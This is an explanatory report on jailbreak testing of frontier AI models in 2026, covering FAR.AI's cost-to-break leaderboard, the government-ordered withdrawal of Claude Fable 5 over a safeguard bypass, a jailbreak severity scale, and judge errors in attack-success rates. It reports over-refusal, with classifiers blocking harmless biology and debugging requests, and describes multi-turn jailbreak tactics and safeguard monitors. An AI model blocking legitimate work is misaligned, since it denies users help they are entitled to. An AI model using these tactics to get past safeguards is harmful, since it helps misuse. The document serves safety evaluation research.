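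An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and 63 successes may include many variations on a single idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what someone would pay who stops at the first reliable attack:

expected cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

This imagined attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and otherwise tests it on 103, enough to distinguish a 75% success rate from 85% fairly reliably. The estimated cost is $102 to $206 for Grok in the four domains where it broke, and $307 to $581 for Gemini. An attacker who skips the eight-request check would pay an estimated $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini.

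The published cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain is $24 averaged over all successes, $206 for the careful attacker and $954 for the careless one. The launch post gives the $24 figure. When the team varied its assumptions, the costs changed considerably, but Grok was always the cheapest to break and Gemini the second cheapest, so this order is more reliable than any of the dollar amounts.

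### What a search that finds nothing can prove

Dividing by zero successes gives no price, so the $14,200 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a statistical argument. If a share *p* of all candidate attacks works, the chance that *n* random candidates all fail is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The chance that 1,000 candidates all fail drops to 5% when *p*, the share that work, is about 0.003. A tester who sees 1,000 failures can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about three candidates in 1,000 work, and that an attacker drawing at random would need to try at least 333 on average to find one that does.

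The bound grows with the tester's budget. In a hypothetical test where each candidate costs $3, 1,000 failures cost the tester $3,000 and give a lower bound of about $1,000. With 10,000 failures, the bound rises to about $10,000, even though the model's safeguards are the same. With a smaller budget, FAR.AI could only have published a lower figure for the same two models.

The bound also doesn't show which of the models that share it was hardest to break. Timm and colleagues give the same figure of $14,200 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain, and for Grok and Gemini in biology, whether or not the attacker uses the quick check. Their formula includes each model's price per attempt, so separate estimates would normally differ. The shared figure is best read as "none found".

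The bound also doesn't rule out a large number of working attacks. If 0.3% of 100 million combinations worked, an attacker would have 300,000 to find. The bound is an average, so a lucky attacker could find one on the first day.

FAR.AI's headline claim that costs vary "over a hundredfold" compares two kinds of figure, since $58 is an average over many successes and $14,200 is a bound for a careful attacker who wants only one. If both figures are for the careful attacker, the gap within a domain is at least 69 to 139 times for Grok and 24 to 46 times for Gemini. These are still very large differences between products on sale in the same week.

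### What the price leaves out

The prices cover only API charges for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, including the techniques, the software that combines them and a judge that can recognise a useful answer. Someone starting from nothing would need much more time. FAR.AI acknowledges this and describes the figures as a measure of difficulty, not a market price.

For experts, the test could instead overstate how hard the models are to break, because it left out the adaptive attacks a skilled person would use. Cisco tested 15 models with both single messages and attacks that continued over several turns. The success rate was higher in the longer attacks for two of the models that had looked safest, rising from 2.2% to 11.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4. Amazon's three Nova models, however, resisted the longer attacks better than the single messages. Someone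 had also found a bypass for Fable 5 itself in June, a few weeks before FAR.AI's test.

An attacker may not need a universal jailbreak either. A person with one goal needs answers to perhaps a dozen related questions, and an attack that fails on most questions in a domain could still work on those.

Gleave estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Davies (2025) gave one comparison in which attacks took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric", and dollar cost is a rough one too. In an earlier test with an automated attacker, the cost of breaking six small models ranged from $0.52 to $10.21 each, according to gentic.news. Those amounts can't be compared with FAR.AI's because the attackers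 had different tools and goals.

### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI published the leaderboard with a proposed industry minimum, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under version 1.0, no known attack, or one that someone could easily find by combining the listed techniques, should reliably get usable help with the five kinds of threat. The standard covers only fixed attacks, and FAR.AI plans to raise it as attacks and defences improve.

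An observer learns much more when a model fails the standard than when it passes. A model that passes may still fall to an adaptive attack or help with crimes outside the five domains. But if a model fails, competitors have already shown how to fix the weakness, so its developer can't argue that the problem is unsolved. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI services, or use it to decide which models to test more closely.

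Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defence: monitoring the reasoning trace and the model's activations, filtering inputs and outputs separately, training the model to put the developer's rules above the user's, and testing attacks in combination. If a developer could have only one layer, Gleave would choose a monitor that reads the whole transcript of a model that has to reason before answering. Gleave's team can usually jailbreak the model but struggles to stop it from writing about the harm it is about to do. Gleave also warns that activation probes can weaken a layered defence, because several layers may then depend on the same internal signals and fail together.

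The standard's main gap is over-refusal, which the leaderboard can't measure because it used only harmful requests. This is a practical concern for the models that passed. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the service treated it as a biology question and switched to a less capable Claude model. Gleave thinks such wide safety margins are workable in biology but not in cybersecurity, where malicious code can look much like an ordinary driver and programmers are the most valuable customers. A standard that also limited how often models refuse harmless requests would be harder to meet and more useful to buyers.

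### Does the weakest model set the risk?

FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will try another, so everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest models available. If this is right, Anthropic's and OpenAI's work protects the public much less than their scores suggest.

How much less depends on how many attackers switch. Suppose that attackers start out evenly divided among four models, two of which they can break, and that a share *s* of those who fail keep trying until something works. Then

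share who succeed = ½ + ½*s*

If nobody switches models, half of attackers succeed. If one in five switches, 60% succeed, and if everyone switches, all of them do. Fixing one of the two weak models would lower the success rate from 60% to 40% if one in five switches, but would change nothing if everyone does. The weakest-model argument therefore applies more to persistent attackers than to impulsive ones, who may never open a second app.

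There is some evidence about persistent attackers. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found signs that members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian terrorist group, had used six chatbots, and Gleave describes training across the group's cells in how to jailbreak them. Using several chatbots shows that the group was not tied to one company, but it doesn't prove that members switched because of refusals. The launch post concedes that other attackers may give up, settle for something less harmful, or attract enough attention with their attempts to be caught.

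The argument also assumes that the models are about equally useful once broken. An attacker driven from a strong model to a much weaker one gets less useful help, even if the weaker model answers every question. In hacking, the difference may be small. As of 25 November 2026, Claude Opus 5 had solved 22 of 100 tasks on BB Arena, a benchmark that tests whether models can find and prove flaws in web software. The later Grok 4.6 had solved 21 and GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 12. Refusals may have lowered some of these scores. F5 (2026), a security company, ranked Fable 5 first for both security and capability in its own August ranking.

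Taken literally, the argument also applies to models outside the test. Struppek and colleagues had already broken DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which anyone can download, almost every time they tried. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model. Even if Google and SpaceXAI matched the best safeguards, persistent attackers could switch to open-weight models, as Gleave acknowledges. Improving the safeguards would still be worthwhile, because it would stop the people who don't switch and deny the rest any capabilities that Grok and Gemini have but open models lack.

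### Replies and later results

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that the results do not comprehensively assess Gemini, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. SpaceXAI did not respond to a reporter's request for comment. Anthropic credited its sustained investment in safeguards.

Shah's point about severity is fair. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate or gave any uplift. In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, like the one security teams use for software flaws. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), it grades a jailbreak by the capability it gives, its scope and how easy it is to use. FAR.AI's test provides evidence on scope and ease of use but very little on capability.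 Even so, severity is a poor defence when 231 hand-picked attacks each unlocked at least three quarters of a domain such as chemical weapons or explosives.

FAR.AI has connections to the companies it ranks. It tests models for developers, and it told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic how often their models agreed to persuade simulated users on harmful topics such as radicalisation. Newer models from all three companies then made far fewer such attempts, according to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. A company that works closely with FAR.AI may have more chances to fix the kinds of weakness FAR.AI looks for. That would make its models safer, but it could also make FAR.AI's test a little easier for them than an unfamiliar one. Companies also respond to reports differently. Gleave says one developer, when told of a serious universal jailbreak, said it wasn't on the roadmap, while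 another gave the same kind of finding top priority.

FAR.AI promised to add new models to the leaderboard as they come out, and a section on open-weight models once it has worked out a fair standard for them. The July figures already describe older products. In November, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported that a single attack attempt involving chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of success against Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's model was still easier to break than OpenAI's, but a success rate per attempt can't be converted into FAR.AI's dollar figures, so it doesn't show how much the cost of breaking Gemini has risen since July.

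## Claude Fable 5: release, withdrawal and return

Claude Fable 5 was off the market for more than half of June because of a single bypass, though FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in July. The US government treated the bypass as a threat to national security. Anthropic considered it minor because older and weaker models could produce the same results. The industry had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was, and Anthropic has since tried to create one.

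### The launch on 9 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. It provided Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders and companies that run critical infrastructure. Everyone else got Fable 5. Its classifiers sent suspected distillation attempts and requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8.

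In biology and chemistry, the classifiers diverted most requests, including harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, describing the company as "deliberately more conservative" at launch. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on the two models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

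Tests before launch gave mixed results. An outside partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help with planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and avoiding detection. The model complied with none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 public jailbreaks. Anthropic reported in its launch post that bug bounty participants had spent more than 1,000 hours on the model without finding a universal jailbreak.

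The UK AI Security Institute got further in much less time. Its red team leader, Xander Davies, wrote on launch day that the team had developed a jailbreak in only a few hours that got the model to give malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, the jailbreak sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task with software tools. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes Davies as calling this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak.

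These results are compatible, because the institute's experts built an attack for this particular system. Their few hours achieved more than the bounty's 1,000.

Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as any prompt, script or harness (the software that runs a model) that lets a user interact with the model as if it had no safeguards. The institute's attack did not meet this definition because it worked only some of the time on longer tasks, but it would still have been enough for someone who only wanted answers to a few harmful questions.

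Anthropic mentioned the institute's progress in its launch post but released the model anyway. It argued that nobody can completely prevent universal jailbreaks, and that the goal is to make them slow and costly enough for the company to detect before anyone uses them at scale. The institute's result weakened that argument because it took only a few hours. However, few attackers have the institute's skills, and an ordinary customer might have triggered account monitoring in the process.

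Anthropic also said that the US government, the UK institute and other organisations had tested the models for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Quartz (2026). This was accurate, but it gave no indication of how far the UK team had got.

Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

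### Amazon's report and the government's order

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability.

Amazon called administration officials about the report on the evening of Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among those who raised the alarm, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). It is unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative. An unnamed source told Politico that the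 government had asked Amazon for feedback on it.

At about 5:30 p.m. on Friday, the White House sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls on both models. The Commerce Department's directive barred all foreign nationals from using them, including people in allied countries and Anthropic's non-citizen employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5, less than four days after its release.

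Nolan describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The order also cut off the Project Glasswing defenders' access to Mythos 5. The bypass made no difference to them, because their version already ran without the cyber safeguards that Amazon had bypassed.

### Each side's account

The administration says it tried to avoid the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a jailbreak, and that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the administration then reluctantly imposed the controls. An official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company. Another source, familiar with the government's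 thinking, accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and provided no details. Anthropic said publicly that it had received only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", and it called the order a misunderstanding.

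In both accounts, Amodei spoke with officials on Friday and considered the bypass too narrow to justify withdrawing the model. The accounts differ on how much warning and information Anthropic received. Much of this comes from unnamed sources with an interest in the outcome, so it is hard to judge whether the company turned down a reasonable request or never got a proper chance to respond.

Anthropic tried to reproduce Amazon's results with less capable models and found that many of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work, which the classifiers had been blocking as a precaution.

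This is a strong argument, but Anthropic ran the comparison and doesn't describe how it prompted the weaker models, which matters because a flaw is easier to find when the tester already knows where to look. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line with what's actually in the research report", because defenders need this kind of help from AI models.

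The administration seems to have worried more about what the model could do without its safeguards than about the particular flaws Amazon found. An official told Axios that other models on the market weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the level Mythos had set. On this view, any flaw in Fable 5's safeguards is alarming because the next one might expose abilities that no other public model has. Anthropic responds that jailbreaks are often narrow, so bypassing the safeguards for one harmless task doesn't bypass them for dangerous ones.

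The UK institute's findings would have supported the government's concern better than Amazon's did, because the institute had obtained openly malicious help from the model. SiliconANGLE initially linked the order to the institute's work, but Anthropic and most news reports trace it to Amazon. Semafor reported that the order may also have stemmed from a suspicion within the government that a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access with the company.

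Anthropic warned that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That would be true if any bypass justified withdrawal, because the UK institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the end of 2025. A rule limited to models at or above Mythos's level would affect far fewer products, but their release would still depend on a standard that no developer can fully meet.

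Other critics objected to how the government had acted. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, called the order "simply cartoonish". Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could discourage companies from being open with the government about their models. Less openness would seriously hamper outside testing.

### The new classifier and the return

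Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. In a very small share of the rest, the model may give information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The figure covers only one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle others. FAR.AI's July test is better evidence about the safeguards as a whole, although it didn't include adaptive attacks like the UK institute's.

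Tom's Hardware reported that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so if Anthropic is right, the department's experts thought highly of safeguards that the department had just treated as inadequate.

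Anthropic also committed to giving government officials earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, share the new safeguards it builds in response, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Soon afterwards, the government also required a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

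### What the cyber classifiers block

After the relaunch, Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should and shouldn't stop. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes it as a scheme for deciding whether to allow, monitor or block a request. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
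|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, smuggling out stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks that test a system's security), developing exploits, security tests of payment systems | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to known legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
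| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs and existing malware | Allow, apart from occasional errors |

The categories reflect how much a capability helps attackers compared with defenders. Defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as methods of avoiding detection, but Anthropic blocks them because they are common in real attacks and can do great harm. Many security professionals do high-risk work as part of their ordinary jobs, and whether it is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission. Anthropic also analyses past usage, including requests that the classifiers allowed, for patterns of misuse.

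Vulnerability searches are the hardest to sort because they fall into two of the four categories. Anthropic wants to block searches for flaws that other widely available models couldn't find and allow searches for easier ones, since defenders need to find and fix them. But a classifier has to classify each request before anyone knows what the search will find. Which searches should be blocked also changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. The classifier must therefore rely on rough signs of difficulty or danger, so it will block some easy searches and allow some hard ones.

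These classifiers don't cover fraud, scams or cryptocurrency theft unless they involve malware or another cyber element. Separate classifiers cover some of the activities on Anthropic's out-of-scope list, and Anthropic doesn't consider others harmful.

### Complaints after the return

Within days of the relaunch, some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse, saying that it censored basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks more than before. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic acknowledged on X that some routine coding tasks would go to Opus 4.8, and promised to try to "better distinguish genuine misuse from legitimate requests" in the coming weeks.

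The new classifier explains the coding complaints. When Anthropic announced the relaunch, it said the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it gave no figure for the increase. Anthropic lists debugging as a benign use, so by its own standard these blocks were errors it had decided to accept.

The complaints about biology are harder to connect with the new classifier, which targeted a cybersecurity technique. Fable 5 had diverted most biology and chemistry requests since its first day, and many users may not have noticed in the few days before the shutdown. Without rates from before and after, the complaints aren't enough to tell how much stricter the service had become.

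The government's order made this trade-off worse for ordinary users. Anthropic lost its most important product for almost three weeks because of a missed bypass, but it loses only a little goodwill when it wrongly blocks a debugging request. Any company in that position has good reason to block too much.

### A draft scale for jailbreaks

In the same document, Anthropic published an early draft of the severity scale it was developing with other companies, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each step up is supposed to be several times more serious than the last. Graders score a jailbreak on four questions:

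- **Capability gain:** how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models?
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with language models does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker get hold of the technique?

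The sum of the four scores sets a provisional level. Graders can raise that level but not lower it. For example, they might raise it if the jailbreak has already exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to fix it.

A score of zero for capability gain ends the grading and makes the finding CJS-0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

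A hypothetical case shows how the scores interact. A researcher spends months developing a jailbreak for a leading model and reports it privately. The jailbreak lets the model find flaws, in many kinds of software, that only top experts could otherwise find, but a skilled user needs dozens of attempts each time. For simplicity, each question in this example is worth up to 4 points, and totals of 1 to 4, 5 to 8, 9 to 12 and 13 to 16 correspond to CJS-1 through CJS-4.

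| Situation | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher reports it privately | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 8 | CJS-2 |
| Someone posts it online | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 12 | CJS-3 |
| A free model can find the same flaws | 0 | – | – | – | – | CJS-0 |

The jailbreak and the model are the same in all three rows, so the rating measures the danger at a particular time. Graders would have to repeat it as techniques spread and other models improve. In the final row, a free model has caught up, and the jailbreak drops to the bottom of the scale even though attackers can now do more than before. The scale measures how much danger one jailbreak adds, which is useful for deciding what a developer should fix first, but it doesn't measure how dangerous AI models are overall.

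Adding the scores can also produce odd rankings. If the four questions carry equal weight, a public, easy and broad jailbreak that gives attackers only a slight advantage would score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13, compared with 8 for the private expert-level jailbreak. This makes some sense, since thousands of people could use the public one that day. But a government worried about a single skilled attacker would probably rank the private one higher.

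According to Anthropic, Amazon's finding gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, so it would be CJS-0 or close to it. The scale gives decisive weight to the same point Anthropic had used to defend itself in June, which is convenient for the company. Still, comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a reasonable way to judge its effect, and the scale would have given both sides something specific to test. CAISI could have given the same task to several weaker models and checked whether they succeeded.

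A severity rating depends heavily on who assigns it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies contest the severity of reports even from FAR.AI, which has good contacts at many developers, and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. Published criteria would make such disputes easier to follow, but a company could still choose the models it uses for comparison.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version and the November pause

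In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a severity scale that covers largely the same topics. The three factors Ferreira lists closely match the first three questions in Anthropic's draft. Ferreira compares the proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* discusses how companies might use a jailbreak scale, and the history of CVSS suggests an answer. CVSS gave companies a common way to rate software flaws, but a high score doesn't mean that anyone will exploit the flaw. Security specialists later developed one system to estimate the chance of exploitation and another to help organisations decide how urgently to act. A jailbreak scale would probably need similar additions before a developer could use it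 to decide whether to withdraw a model, or a government could use it to decide whether to order a withdrawal.

At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Anthropic had been able to release Fable 5 quickly, despite imperfect filters, by setting them to block many harmless requests from programmers and biologists. Under the pause, the public has to wait for new models, and Anthropic gives up the revenue they would have brought in.

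## Public rankings in late 2026 and why they disagree

FAR.AI's leaderboard ranked four models by the cost of breaking them. Three other sets of results, all from November and December 2026, use different measures: Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, and a test of cyber misuse by the data company Scale AI. Where these sources overlap, they agree on the biggest differences between models. The order among the best models depends heavily on how the testers attacked them and what they counted as a successful attack.

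### Three sets of results

The Frontier Hazard Tracker covers nine kinds of risk, including misuse and misbehaviour by the models themselves. Its benchmarks for chemical and biological weapons each rank 54 models. Gray Swan attacks every model with jailbreaks, some in one message and some over several turns, and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. It finds attacks through public contests and keeps its benchmark questions private so that they stay out of training data. These are the results for three models from mid-November:

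| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Safety Index on 1 December, with 56 models. The index combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques. The index covers weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and child safety. The company deliberately started with harms that almost everyone condemns and left out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement. Each model's score combines the share of harmful requests it refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and refusals count for more.

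Scale's test is the narrowest. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes 1,849 human-written prompts covering eight kinds of attacker skill and using 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. In September, Scale sent each prompt to six models as a single message. A language model judged the responses and counted a violation when a response was both offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the prompts, or about 814. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%, or at most 18 prompts each.

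| | Hazard Tracker (weapons) | Safety Index | Scale's cyber test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 54 | 56 | 6, unnamed |
| Attacks | One message or several turns | Public prompt sets and common jailbreaks | One message |
| Harmless requests in the score | No | Yes | No |
| Score | Chance of a break per attempt | Weighted average of two rates | Share of prompts with a violation |

The rankings also test models under different safeguards. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developers' own endpoints, where any filters can block a request, but runs open-weight models locally without classifiers. This is a sensible way to find out which model a determined person could most easily misuse, but a poor way to compare refusal training, because a filter may block requests that a closed model would have answered. Gray Swan and Scale give their headline rates without saying whether filters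 were active. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should report results both with and without safeguards, which would also be useful in public rankings.

### Where the results agree

OpenAI's recent models have been harder to break than Google's in three tests. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol and hundreds for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Gray Swan's November figures, both GPT-6.2 models were ahead of Gemini 4 Neon on chemical and biological weapons. Cisco compared older models in May, and GPT-5.4 did better than Gemini 3 Pro both against single messages and in longer conversations. These tests used different attacks and judges, so a flaw in any one of them is unlikely to explain the result.

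Open-weight models tend to do worst. Scale's 44% is one example, although it describes only one model. In Gray Swan's November contest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from Nvidia's open-weight family, was the easiest of the 24 ranked models to break: 11.4% of attempts succeeded. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest, at 0.3%.

The sources seem to conflict on biology. It was the best-protected domain in FAR.AI's test, but all three models in the Gray Swan table were easier to break on biological weapons than on chemical ones. Both results could be right, because FAR.AI counted only universal jailbreaks, while Gray Swan counts individual breaks. A filter that stops most biology questions but regularly lets a few through would do very well on FAR.AI's test and less well on Gray Swan's.

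Scale's results are hard to check against the others because the company doesn't name the six models. A buyer can use them to compare closed and open models as groups, but not to choose between two products.

### What counts as a successful attack

Two testers who send the same prompts to the same model can publish different attack success rates if they define harmful responses differently. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers to find out how researchers decide that a response is harmful. Only five papers developed their own definition. Another 23 borrowed one from earlier work, 18 left it to the judging model or classifier, and 23 gave none. Some papers combined approaches.

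The team then held the responses constant and changed only the judge. It used 520 harmful requests, two older open-weight models from Meta (Llama-2 and Llama-3) and two attacks, which produced 2,080 responses. One of the researchers labelled the 1,040 responses to the weaker attack by hand and found 48 successes. Eight automated evaluators, all of types common in the 76 papers, judged the same responses. The published errors for four of them are enough to work out how many of each evaluator's "successes" matched the human labels:

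| Evaluator | Successes counted | Also successes by human label | Human-labelled successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 68 | 41 | 7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 45 | 3 |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 27 | 21 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 13 | 35 |

Keyword matching, the crudest method, counts every response without a common refusal phrase as a successful attack. Here, 27 of the 68 responses it counted as successes (40%) weren't harmful by the human standard. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked for fake news writes an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it isn't true. Keyword matching counts this as a success because the model didn't refuse. It would make the same mistake with many of the limited but safe answers that OpenAI's safe-completion training encourages.

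OpenAI Moderation, a filter for harmful text, came closer to the human count than keyword matching did, but only because its false positives and false negatives nearly cancelled out. It has no category for misinformation, so it missed many fake news stories. It also reads only the response, not the request, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. An evaluator can therefore produce a plausible total without identifying the right responses.

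Because of these errors, two automated evaluators ranked the same models in opposite orders. According to the human labels, the attack succeeded about equally often against Llama-2 (4.2%) and Llama-3 (5.0%). Llama-3 looks safer under the HarmBench classifier (4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3) but more dangerous under OpenAI Moderation (3.5% and 7.7%). The HarmBench gap is no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but a paper that used only one of these evaluators might well have reported that one model was safer.

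The threshold for counting an attack as successful also matters. When one judge rated one set of responses from 1 to 5, the attack success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% if only scores of 5 did.

The human labels aren't a perfect standard either. They come from one person, who counted instructions for a weapon even if they wouldn't work, but counted fake news only if it was believable enough to do harm. Someone else could reasonably have labelled some responses differently. Llama-2 and Llama-3 are also very different from today's reasoning models. But all eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, and all eight found the second attack far more successful than the first. Only large differences held up consistently when the evaluator changed.

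### Why judge errors matter most for the best models

A judge's mistakes affect low rates much more than high ones. The rate that a test reports is

measured rate = true rate × share of harmful answers caught + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Compared with the human labels, keyword matching caught 85% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the others. It would therefore report a harmful-answer rate of 2.7% for a model that never gave harmful help. It would report about 3.5% for a model with a true rate of 1% and about 7% for one with a true rate of 5%, so a fivefold difference would look like a twofold one.

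Gray Swan's figures for the newest models lie between 1.4% and 6.2%, so false alarms on this scale would distort them badly. Some evidence suggests that its judging is more accurate than that, at least in its contests. GPT-6.1 Terra's rate of 0.3% includes any false alarms, so the judge can't have wrongly flagged more than about 0.3% of the attempts on that model. The same reasoning puts the false-alarm rate in Scale's test below 1% for the two models that did best. It doesn't give an upper limit for models that write longer or more ambiguous answers, which are harder to judge, and it doesn't show how many harmful answers the judge missed.

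Sampling error adds to the problem. If Gray Swan had made 1,000 independent attempts on each model, the 0.9-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on chemical weapons would have a margin of error of about 1.2 points. Gray Swan would need several thousand attempts on each model to be confident about which is safer.

### Single messages and longer conversations

Cisco's report on 15 closed models measured how much the number of turns changes a ranking. It tested each model with 2,006 single prompts and an average of about 97 conversations in which the attacker could respond to refusals by rephrasing, splitting up the task or escalating gradually.

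Claude Opus 4.5 did best against single prompts, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite overtook it in conversations, with an attack success rate of 7.9% compared with 11.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. Nova 2 Lite did worse against single prompts, ranking behind both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Gemini 3 Pro's attack success rate rose from 18.1% with single prompts to 73.4% in conversations. The two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the 15 models.

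This evidence is too weak to rank Nova 2 Lite first. Each model faced about 466 attacks in conversation, and even if these were all independent, the 3.3-point gap between Nova 2 Lite and Claude Opus 4.5 would have a margin of error of almost 4 points. Attacks within one conversation resemble each other, so the true margin is larger. The changes of 50 points or more are too large for this margin to explain.

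The subject matter may also explain part of the difference. The failures on single prompts were concentrated in hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. A model that swears on request loses marks there, but that is weak evidence of whether it would help someone build a weapon.

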